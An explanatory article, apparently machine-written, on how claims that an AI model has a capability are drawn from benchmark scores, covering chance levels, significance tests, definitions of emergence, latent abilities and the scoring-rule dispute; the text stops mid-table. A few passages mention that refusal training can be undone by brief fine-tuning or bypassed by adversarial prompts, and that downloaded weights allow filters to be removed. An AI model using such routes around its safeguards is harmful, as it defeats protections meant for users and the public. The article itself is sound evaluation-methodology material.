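# Deciding whether an AI model has a capability: score thresholds, sample size and significance tests

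## How a test score becomes a claim about a capability

Researchers learn what an AI model can do mostly by giving it a set of questions, marking the answers and reporting the average score. From that average they often conclude that the model has some ability, lacks it, or gained it at a certain point in its development. The conclusion also depends on how they define having the ability, how they mark answers, what score they expect from pure guessing, and how far above that score a result must be to count. Researchers who make these choices differently can publish opposite findings from the same numbers.

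### Models, scale and checkpoints

Most of the disputed claims concern large language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines these as AI models that learn from large amounts of text to do language tasks, such as writing, translating or summarising. A model's parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them repeatedly to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text.

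Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, name three measures of a model's scale, or loosely its size: the amount of computation used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), the number of parameters, and the size of the training dataset. These usually grow together, but which of two models is larger can depend on the measure. Gopher and Chinchilla, two models from the early 2020s, took similar amounts of computation to train, but Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters.

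Developers can save copies of a model, called checkpoints, while it trains. Testing a series of checkpoints shows how the model's scores changed as it learned. Much of this research, including the study of word meanings in *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), uses Pythia, an openly published family of models with 154 checkpoints each. The checkpoints are close together at first, at training steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then come every thousand steps up to step 143,000.

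A training run is one complete training of a model. Its course depends partly on random choices, such as the starting values of the model's parameters and the order of the data. A number called the seed fixes these choices. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten Pythia runs with different seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

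### Questions, scores and guessing

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers can give to many models. A scoring rule turns each answer into a number, and the mean score is the average of those numbers over all the questions. On a multiple-choice test, the right option usually scores 1 and any other scores 0, so the mean score is the share of correct answers.

When the model has to write its own answer, the scoring rule may require an exact match with a reference answer or give partial credit for a close one. For some multiple-choice tests, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using the probability the model gave to the right option as the score, such as 0.4, instead of scoring the option it picks as 1 or 0. This is possible because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word.

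The chance level is the average score that guessing would produce. It is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, 50% on a true-or-false test, and close to zero on a test that requires writing out the answer to a long addition. A score of 40% would therefore be far above chance on the addition test but below chance on the true-or-false test.

The score also depends on elicitation, which is what testers do to bring out a model's abilities. They may put a few solved examples before each question (few-shot prompting), let the model write out its reasoning, or give it tools. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that testers may miss abilities if they do too little elicitation, and may also misjudge the model if they fit their prompts too closely to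 the test.

### Scores as estimates

People who read a test score usually want to know how the model would do on other, similar questions. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A claim about a capability is nearly always a claim about generalized accuracy, which a test can only estimate.

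To work out how good the estimate is, Miller treats the questions as a random draw from an unlimited pool. Nobody writes a benchmark that way, so this is an idealisation, but it makes the arithmetic possible. A different draw would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured mean score and the true one that results from this luck of the draw. For right-or-wrong marking, with mean score $\bar{s}$ and $n$ questions, it is

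$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$$

Miller uses the example of an invented model that answers 65.5% of 5,000 mathematics questions correctly. The formula gives a standard error of 0.67 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 64.2% to 66.8%.

The "95%" means that if researchers computed such intervals repeatedly, and all their assumptions held, about 95 in 100 would contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that this does not give a 95% probability that the true value lies in this particular interval.

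Luck comes from the model's answers as well as from the questions. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, two tests of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

To test whether a score is better than guessing, researchers start from a null hypothesis, in this case that the model is guessing, and work out what scores guessing would produce. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose a model answers all three questions correctly on a test with four options per question. A guesser would do that with probability $(1/4)^3$, or 1 in 64, so the p-value is about 0.016. By convention, researchers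 call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. This result is therefore significant, although few people would conclude from three questions that a model has a capability.

The p-value of 0.016 was calculated by assuming that the model was guessing, so it does not mean there is a 1.6% chance that the model was guessing. A large p-value does not show that the model was guessing either, because a modest skill may fit the same score just as well. Both mistakes are common even among people with statistical training. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found misreadings in every group. They also note that Ronald Fisher, the statistician behind much of the method, first proposed a level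 like 0.05 as a sign that a result deserved further attention.

### Emergent abilities

The boldest claim people make from test scores is that an ability appeared where there had been none. Wei and colleagues gave this claim its standard form, drawing on the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", which describes how large systems show behaviour that their parts do not. They call a language model's ability emergent when smaller models lack it and it is "present in larger models". They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability simply by extending the trend of the smaller models' scores.

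Scores for such an ability stay near chance over a wide range of scales, then climb well above it once scale passes some threshold. Wei and colleagues do not treat that threshold as a fixed property of the ability, since better training data, for instance, might lower it.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that researchers most often use Wei and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability, which is one that small models lack and large ones have. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines emergent capabilities without reference to size, as ones that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full knowledge of the training setup. An ability that only large models have, but that was correctly forecast from other evidence, would meet Wei and colleagues' definition but not the glossary's. Berti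 and colleagues also describe a stricter proposal from the complexity researchers David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, under which a jump in a benchmark curve would count as emergence only if a simpler internal mechanism explained the new behaviour.

Wei and colleagues' definition compares finished models of different sizes. Researchers also apply it to a single training run, comparing early checkpoints with late ones, and they call the first scale or checkpoint at which the ability counts as present its onset. In both cases, they are supposed to judge from the graph whether the ability is present, but the definition gives no numbers for "near-random" or "substantially above random". The sharpness of the rise is also disputed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the definition alongside the objection that the choice of scoring rule produces the jump.

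### Three scores and three verdicts

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains one model and saves three checkpoints. Each checkpoint takes the same test of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions and gets one point for each correct answer.

| Checkpoint | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Early | 26% |
| Middle | 31% |
| Late | 38% |
| *Expected from guessing* | *25%* |

Three researchers, Ruth, Omar and Ingrid, get these figures and have to say when the model acquired the ability that the test is about.

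Ruth dates the ability to the earliest checkpoint whose score is significantly above 25%. For Ruth, having the ability means having learned something relevant, and a score that guessing cannot plausibly explain shows that the model has done so. Researchers use similar rules. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026), which examines what a heavily compressed model can still do, counts a task as a demonstrated capability only if the model's score is more than two standard errors above both the chance level and the score it would get by always giving the most common answer.

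Omar finds no ability at any of the checkpoints. He requires a score of at least 50%, because a model that gets 62 questions in 100 wrong cannot do the task in any sense that a user would recognise. A halfway threshold is practical, but its meaning depends on whether it is half of a perfect score or half of the run's own maximum. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) initially defined the onset of a copying skill as half of the highest value that each run reached, but switched to absolute thresholds after one anomalous reading late in training made that definition unreliable. On the invented test, half of the run's maximum would be 19%, which is below the score expected from guessing.

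Ingrid doubts that the results in the table generalize, because the three checkpoints come from one training run with one seed. Another run of the same model might have reached 38% sooner, or never reached it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* offers some support for her doubt, citing findings that, on many tasks, models of equal size either succeed reliably or fail entirely depending on the seed.

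### The choices behind a verdict

None of the three has made a slip in arithmetic. They part ways over choices that somebody must make between the model's answers and the sentence "it can do this":

1. What a capability is. Ruth's standard is any trace of the relevant skill, and Omar's is a level of success worth relying on.
2. How to score an answer. One point or none is a coarse rule, and a finer one might show a steady climb or an abrupt one in the same model.
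3. How to compare the mean score with guessing, and whether 25% is the right figure for this test in the first place.
4. How many questions to ask. With 100 of them the score moves in steps of one percentage point, and luck can easily move it by several.
5. Where to put the pass mark, and whether to fix it before seeing the scores.
6. How to read a series. Three checkpoints give three occasions for a lucky score, and they leave gaps in which the real change may have happened.
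7. How far the verdict reaches: to this checkpoint, to other runs of the same model, or to language models as a kind.

Published guidance covers these choices unevenly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released as a draft for comment in January 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells testers to define precisely, in advance, what they mean to measure and to report the uncertainty of their results. Its guide excludes the interpretation of results, which is what Ruth and Omar disagree about.

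### What depends on the answer

Scientists who study how abilities arise need to know when in training they appear. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models to investigate when skills appear and in what order. A different rule for onset can shift these times, and may change the order if some skills take longer than others to reach the new mark. Researchers who study mechanisms also need the time of onset, so that they know where in the run to look for what changed inside the network. In the example, Ruth's rule may give them a point to investigate, but Omar's gives them none.

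Forecasters depend on the same judgement. Training computation and parameter counts are easy to plot, but *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) points out that they are inputs and do not measure capability by themselves. Forecasting what the next model will be able to do requires a record of what earlier ones could do, and each entry in that record depends on someone's rule for deciding whether a model has a capability. Alex Tamkin, then a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, asked in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, "How do we not get surprised by the next generation of models?"

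The stakes are highest when a company decides whether and how to release a model. Many developers have published safety frameworks that require certain precautions once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Here the developer wants to establish that an ability is absent, and each rule has a drawback. If the 100 questions were about weapons, the late checkpoint would pass as harmless under Omar's mark, despite scoring 13 points above guessing. Under Ruth's, the developer would have to add safeguards as soon as a score was significantly above 25%, even if the model was still wrong far too often to be useful to anybody.

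## What it means for a model to have a capability

Ruth and Omar interpret the same 38% differently because they mean different things by "having an ability". Published definitions differ in the same way, and also in whether they judge a model by what it did on the test or by what it would do with a better prompt, a different answer format or a little more training.

### Scores above a baseline

Under the simplest definition, a model can do a task if its mean score is above some baseline. Ruth uses the chance level as the baseline, and Omar uses 50%.

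Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who study how to transfer abilities from one model to another, add a requirement of robustness. They average a measure of success $m$ over a range of questions $q$ and a range of prompts $p$, and compare the result with a baseline $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,\,p}\,[m(M; q, p)] \geq \tau$$

The model $M$ has the capability if this average is significantly above the baseline and stays there after small changes in the wording of the questions and prompts. If the late checkpoint's 38% fell to 27% when a tester replaced "Choose the right answer" with "Pick the correct option", the checkpoint would probably not meet this definition. The definition gives no figure for "significantly" or for "small", so two laboratories could apply it to the same model and disagree.

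A model can get even a robust score without having the ability being tested. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found that it relied largely on shortcuts. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses one of them, which was to treat any sentence made up of words from the premise as following from it. By that rule, "The doctor paid the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor". BERT did worse on questions the researchers wrote to make the shortcuts fail.

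### Success when the model tries

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose a definition that excludes such cases. They define a language model as its parameters and architecture. They treat everything else that affects its answers, including the prompt and the method of choosing each word, as background conditions of the test.

They start by defining a model as able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of questions. They think most researchers already hold this definition. The word "reliably" excludes luck. A program that ignored its input and picked every word at random would occasionally answer any question correctly, but it would have almost no abilities.

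The phrase "some set of background conditions" means that a model can have a capability and still fail because of a bad prompt. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, its display on a particular occasion. An expert who can spot a forged vase does not lose that ability in a dark room. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) lists obstacles that Millière and Rathkopf identified to language models displaying their competence: extra demands in the task, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms inside the model.

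This definition still counts models that get the right answer without doing the task. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model has only repeated a number. A tester who is free to choose any prompt could always choose one that contains the answer.

On Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across questions when it tries. They count a model as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, and they do not assume that the model has intentions. Everyday properties often have this conditional form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of fragility, a disposition to break when struck, which a glass has even if nobody ever strikes it.

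To check whether a model is trying to answer a question such as "23 + 34", a tester changes the input. A relevant change, such as replacing 23 with 24, should change the output, while an irrelevant one, such as rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34", should not. The output doesn't have to be correct, so a model can try and fail. The tester runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail this check, and measures how often the rest are correct.

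The check could matter for Ruth's verdicts. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) note in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that small models have a strong bias towards option A in multiple-choice tests. If the early checkpoint chose A every time, and A was right for 26 of the 100 questions, it would score 26%. Moving the right answers to other positions would not change its choices, so none of the 26 successes would count as an attempt.

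Harding and Sharadin give no numerical threshold for "reliably". They think the threshold depends on the ability, and that for a harmful one, such as producing hate speech, success in even one situation may be a concern.

### Objections to the conditional analysis

In the 1960s, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised the best-known objection to the view that a person has an ability if they would succeed if they tried. Sometimes a person would succeed if they tried, but cannot try. We would hesitate to say that such a person has the ability.

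Developers often train a language model on human ratings of its answers, which makes it less likely to produce harmful text. Harding and Sharadin argue that this leaves most abilities in place and changes only how often the model tries to use them. As evidence, they point out that a little further training undoes the effect and that adversarial prompts bypass it. But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could make the model attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it would be natural to say that it had lost the ability.

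Harding and Sharadin reply that they could adopt an amendment by Mandelkern and colleagues. Under the amendment, a model has the ability only if some action is practically available to it and trying that action would lead to success. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model will produce text that carries out the action. However, Kittle (2023) argues in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* that Mandelkern and colleagues' analysis does not escape the original objection. The amendment also makes the conditional analysis less distinctive, because the verdict would again depend partly on how likely the model is to do the thing.

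The check for trying has limits too, several of which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. It cannot distinguish abilities that produce the same outputs under all conditions, such as real understanding and a very good grasp of word statistics. In translation, nearly any change to the input is relevant, so the tester has no irrelevant change to try.

The check may also overstate weak models' abilities. A model that is unreliable at addition will often give two different wrong answers to two phrasings of the same sum. The tester would discard those answers as non-attempts and keep the stable ones, which are more likely to be right. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

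### Success probabilities

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, define capability one question at a time. For each question $q$ they consider $P(q)$, the probability that a newly generated answer is correct, and set two bounds:

- Below about 0.023, the model is incapable of solving the question.
- At 0.125 or above, it is capable.
- Between the two, the question is in a transitional state.

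With 128 attempts, the lower bound is about 0.023. This follows from the rule of thumb that if $n$ attempts produce no successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends up to about $3/n$. The upper bound is 1/8, the rate at which a model averages one correct answer in eight attempts.

Wang and colleagues call success at the upper bound reliable, but a model there is wrong seven times in eight, and eight attempts have only about a 66% chance of including a correct answer. The bounds also make sense only where guessing rarely succeeds. On the test that Ruth and Omar are arguing about, a model that guesses at random has a 0.25 chance of getting each question right, so it would count as capable of answering them all.

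Analyzing each question separately can show differences in reliability that a mean score hides. The late checkpoint might have a 38% chance of getting each question right. Or it might always answer 17 questions correctly and pick answers at random for the other 83, which would also give it a score of about 38%. In the second case, a user could rely on its answers to those 17 questions but not on the rest.

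### Four hard cases

Suppose a model writes a working solution to a hard programming problem once in every 1,000 attempts. Wang and colleagues' bounds put this rate in the incapable range, and a test of 128 attempts would see no successes about 88% of the time. Ruth's rule could lead to the opposite verdict, because a random guesser would almost never write a working program, and with enough attempts the difference would become significant. On the conditional analysis, the verdict depends on whether the model was really trying in the 999 failures. If it was, it is unreliable and lacks the ability, but if it was refusing, its only real attempt succeeded, which is promising but very weak evidence. Someone who can check solutions automatically may be satisfied with one success in 1,000, so choosing a pass mark includes deciding how many attempts to allow.

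**Knowing the answer but failing the format.** *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions) taking a test about a character's false belief. The model cannot answer in the required format, but it may give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. Its score and its probability of success under that prompt are both zero. On the conditional analysis, it can still have the ability, because a tester may use conditions that don't require the format. That seems right for a scientist studying what the model has learned, but a customer who needs formatted answers would reasonably say that it cannot do the job.

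**Success only after brief fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on examples of one task. Balasubramanian and colleagues call an ability latent if prompting or steering (adding a vector to the model's internal activations as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. By this standard, an ability that needs even brief fine-tuning was absent. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a different model, but they accept success after very little training as indirect evidence that the original could already do the task. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by how much training it takes.

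A model that could write a phishing email but refuses every request for one scores zero. It lacks the ability under a definition based on scores or success probabilities, but has it under the conditional analysis. Harding and Sharadin extend the point to a model behind a perfect content filter, where the model can produce the harmful text but the combined system cannot. A developer judging the risk of releasing the model's parameters needs to know what the model can do without the filter or refusals, because anyone who downloads the parameters can leave out the filter and train away the refusals.

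### Fine-tuning and the point of emergence

Experiments can help distinguish latent abilities from absent ones. If a little help turns failure into success in one model but has no effect on another, the first model probably had a latent ability that the second lacked.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried this with checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an openly published family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tested them on MMLU, which has four-option questions on academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has school-level mathematics problems, among other tests. They measured each checkpoint's progress by its pretraining loss $L$, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, and fitted a line with a bend in it:

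$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

The score stays at the floor $B$ until the loss falls to $E$, the point of emergence, and then rises with slope $A$. Fine-tuning moved this point to weaker checkpoints, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. Snell and colleagues used this pattern to predict where the point would fall without fine-tuning. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could predict it using models trained with about a quarter of the computation used to train the first models that passed it. On two other tests, they needed models trained with about half as much computation as the first to pass.

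Part of the gain from fine-tuning was unrelated to skill, because fine-tuning also raised the scores of models that lacked the skill, probably by teaching them which answers were common. On GSM8K, always giving the most frequent answer in the training data scores 2.6%. Snell and colleagues did not know whether fine-tuning brought out abilities the models already had or sped up a change that was still under way.

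Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues approached the problem by comparing models from different developers. They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and fitted this regression:

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

Here $A$ is the score, $C$ the computation used in pretraining, $c_e$ the point of emergence, $r$ the chance level and $\epsilon$ random noise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is how much higher the newer models score, on average, than older models pretrained with the same amount of computation. The difference was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

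The researchers suspected that developers had begun to include more material resembling the tests, such as questions with answers, in their pretraining data. They call this training on the test task, and distinguish it from training on the test questions. To correct for it, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task-related data. The newer models' lead fell to half a percentage point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. When the researchers fine-tuned only some of the older models, a similar gap appeared between them and the rest, and fine-tuning both groups removed it.

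Fine-tuning also changed the scale at which ability on MMLU seemed to begin:

| Fine-tuning examples | Point of emergence on MMLU (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

The onset moved down by a factor of about 23, roughly from the size of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. This alone does not show that the small models already knew the material, since they may have learned a good deal from the 64,000 fine-tuning examples. The full fine-tuning set for mathematics was larger, at about 600,000 examples.

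A simpler comparison gives better evidence of latent knowledge because it involved no training. In the usual version of MMLU, the prompt lists four labelled options and the model picks one. In the "cloze" version, testers check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. With cloze scoring, the newer models' lead on MMLU shrank from 7 points to less than 1. The newer models had mostly become better at multiple choice, and the older models had about as much knowledge.

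### Random rewards

A model fine-tuned on correct answers may have learned the task from them. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, remove one source of such teaching. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program rewards the model's correct answers, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Mao and colleagues instead assign the rewards at random. They prove that rewards drawn independently of the questions and answers carry no information about which answers are correct. Any improvement must therefore come from what the model already had, combined with the information in the prompts.

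They applied this to checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using computer-generated arithmetic problems and 500 training steps. The response changed as pretraining went on:

- After 34 billion tokens (pieces of text), the checkpoint hardly improved even with correct rewards, gaining 0.4 points on average. Mao and colleagues call this stage dormant.
- After 3,896 billion tokens, it still scored only 2.5% before reinforcement learning. Correct rewards now raised its score by 79.5 points on average, but random ones by only 4.3. This is the receptive stage.
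- Mid-training is a later phase with more curated and task-focused data. After 5 billion tokens of it, the checkpoint scored 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. The name for this stage is autodidactic, or self-taught.

The starting score was a poor guide to what a checkpoint could learn. Two checkpoints that started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. Mao and colleagues also trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint still gained more on average, which suggests that later checkpoints improved not only because they generated better answers to learn from.

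But the results with random rewards are erratic. Four of the eight runs produced most of the 26.8-point gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain, and gains exceeded 10 points at only three. A smaller model, SmolLM2, never reached the autodidactic stage at the checkpoints tested. Mao and colleagues also accept that the models may only have become better at turning what they could already compute into final answers. They would still count that as a capability, but it may fall short of what people mean by knowledge.

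### Adapters too small to teach much

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, limit how much the training can add. Their "shift adapter" leaves the model's parameters unchanged and learns one vector for each layer of the network. It adds the same vectors for every question, so only the original model can distinguish one question from another.

Gröger and colleagues compared a shift adapter with LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights and can adjust its effect to each input. Over 17 tasks and 18 models, mean accuracy was 62.0% with no adaptation, 74.6% with the shift adapter and 74.5% with LoRA. On one model, the shift adapter had about 40,000 trainable parameters, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA. They conclude that the models already had the expertise and only needed to be steered towards using it.

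They then repeated the test on 15 checkpoints of OLMo-2. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the adapter raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. For science questions and several other kinds of task, adapted checkpoints did no better than always giving the most common answer until about 105 billion tokens. Small interventions therefore fail when the model has learned too little, which makes their successes more informative.

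Constant vectors can store some new information, though. Gröger and colleagues included two tasks with arbitrary rules that no model could have seen in pretraining, a letter cipher and a lookup table of words. The shift adapter learned them as well as LoRA did. They attribute this to the model's existing ability to use a table, with the adapter supplying the table itself. So success with a shift adapter is good evidence that the model had the general skill, but it does not show that the model knew the particular facts.

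The adapter also makes it hard to draw the line between latent and absent abilities where Balasubramanian and colleagues draw it. They too add vectors to a model's activations, but they compute them by comparing two versions of another model, without any training. In one experiment, this raised Qwen1.5-7B's score on MATH, a mathematics test, from 8.0% to 20.1%, and by their definition the ability was latent. Gröger and colleagues find their vectors by training, so by the same definition an ability they brought out in a similar way would count as absent. The way a vector was found seems a poor basis for deciding what the model could do before the vector was added.

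### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers have the same argument about using reinforcement learning with correct rewards to improve models' reasoning. Wang and colleagues summarise both sides. Sceptics say that this training only brings out what the base model could already do, because it can reward only solutions that the model produces. They also cite cases in which trained models solved fewer problems than their base models when both had many attempts.

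Wang and colleagues believe the training can create new abilities. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four algebraic systems and tested them on problems that chained two to five operations. Of the problems the models had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% moved above the 0.125 bound, with an average success rate of 0.60.

They explain this with arithmetic. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right with probability 0.3, independently of the other steps, it solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.0024. Raising the probability for each step to 0.7 gives $0.7^5$, or about 0.17. The first result is below the bound for calling the model incapable, and the second is above the bound for calling it capable.

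Sceptics can use the same arithmetic to reply. A model with a success rate of 0.0024 solves the problem about once in 400 attempts, and there is a 73% chance that 128 attempts will all fail. Some of the "new" abilities may therefore have already existed at a rate too low for the test to detect. In this example, the two sides could agree on every probability and disagree only about whether one success in 400 attempts counts as an ability.

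*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a measure of how much a model learned in fine-tuning. Accuracy can rise when training teaches a new skill or when it elicits one the model already had, so a rising score does not distinguish the two. The proposed measure is the number of bits needed to encode the training data while the model is still learning from it, minus the number needed with the finished model. This difference measures the predictive information that the model absorbed. The paper uses toy models to work out when it indicates teaching and when it indicates elicitation.

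### Degrees of capability and the word "emerge"

All these definitions give a yes or no by setting a threshold on something that varies by degree. A success rate can take any value from 0 to 1. An ability can also cover more or fewer kinds of question, hold up under more or fewer phrasings, and take anything from a plain request to thousands of training examples to bring out. Decisions such as whether to release a model do require a yes or no, but the threshold then depends on the decision as well as on the model.

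Mao and colleagues build the amount of help into their definition of a model's "reachability". For a starting checkpoint $\theta_0$ and a training budget $B$, it is the best average performance that any allowed training procedure can achieve:

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}}\; \mathbb{E}\,[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))]$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is a training procedure and $J$ is the score afterwards. A statement of reachability has to include the procedures and budget allowed. For OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining, the full statement would be that it scores 2.5% on the arithmetic problems without further training, and reaches about 82% on average after 500 steps of reinforcement learning with correct rewards. This is more informative than saying only whether it can do arithmetic.

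The meaning of "emerge" also depends on the definition. A capability defined as a score above chance emerges when the score starts to rise, while one defined as a success probability above a bound emerges when the probability crosses that bound. The five-step problem shows how steady progress on each step can make that crossing look abrupt.

On the conditional analysis, a model may have an ability before its score rises, and a sudden rise may mean only that the model has started to try. Harding and Sharadin think that putting solved examples in a prompt works partly by getting the model to try, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it does try. The same jump in score could therefore come from either change.

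If the definition of a capability includes elicitation, the same ability can appear at different points in a training run, depending on how it is elicited. OLMo-2's arithmetic responded to correct rewards earlier in training than it did to random ones. When it first responded to correct rewards, its unaided score was still close to zero. Mao and colleagues found fairly distinct transitions between the stages they describe, but they leave open whether to call these transitions emergence.

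## Whether sudden emergence comes from the scoring rule

When scores jump as models grow, the models may have changed abruptly, or they may have improved steadily while the scoring rule didn't register the early gains.

The dispute is about whether jumps in score are sharp, unpredictable and real, and an argument against one of these properties may not apply to the others. A jump is sharp if the score goes from near chance to well above it over a small range of scale. It is unpredictable if the results from smaller models gave no indication of the scale at which it would happen. It is real if it reflects a change in the models that other reasonable scoring rules would also show.

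### The jumps reported in 2022

Wei and colleagues gathered their examples from published results. For each one they gave the smallest model that scored well above guessing:

| Test | Model family | Parameters | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
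| MMLU, all 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (answering truthfully) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (word meanings) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, and then scores jumped. LaMDA, a Google model family, showed the same pattern, but its score jumped only after about five times as much computation as GPT-3's.

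Results on the Word in Context benchmark show why people found such jumps hard to foresee. When the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested building a different kind of model. PaLM, a Google model trained with about eight times as much computation, later did better than guessing without that redesign.

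The table makes the thresholds look more exact than they are. The Gopher family has no model between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, and training computation grows about 43-fold between those two sizes. Its TruthfulQA score could have risen at any point in that gap, or gradually across it. GPT-3 has a similar gap between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues also raised the main objection to their own evidence. Requiring an exact match with a long answer gives no credit for getting closer, so it can make many small improvements look like one large one. They checked this by measuring cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability, on six tasks where LaMDA's score had jumped. The tasks came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. On all six, the loss fell with model size even among small models whose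 scores were still flat.

They nevertheless called exact-match scoring "at best an incomplete explanation", because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly correct. On three tasks with written answers, the jump appeared under every scoring rule that BIG-Bench provided, including several that give partial credit. The loss curves for written answers also bent at about the scale where scores began to rise sharply. Both sides of the later dispute therefore accept that small models were improving before the jump, but they disagree about whether anything further happened at the jump.

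### How steady progress can look like a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring rules had produced many of the reported jumps. Their argument starts from the finding that a model's loss usually falls smoothly as the model grows. For illustration, they suppose that the loss per token follows a power law in the number of parameters $N$, with constants $c > 0$ and $\alpha < 0$:

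$$\ell(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}$$

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right token, so that probability is

$$p = \exp(-\ell(N))$$

and it also rises smoothly. Now suppose that an answer has $L$ tokens and scores 1 only if all of them are right. If the tokens are independent, like the steps in the earlier five-step problem, the expected score is

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

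A different rule, token edit distance, counts the tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Its expected value is about $L(1-p)$, which changes in a straight line as $p$ changes. For an answer of five tokens, the two rules give:

| Probability of each token being right | Expected accuracy | Expected token edits | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
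| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 4.0 | 97% |
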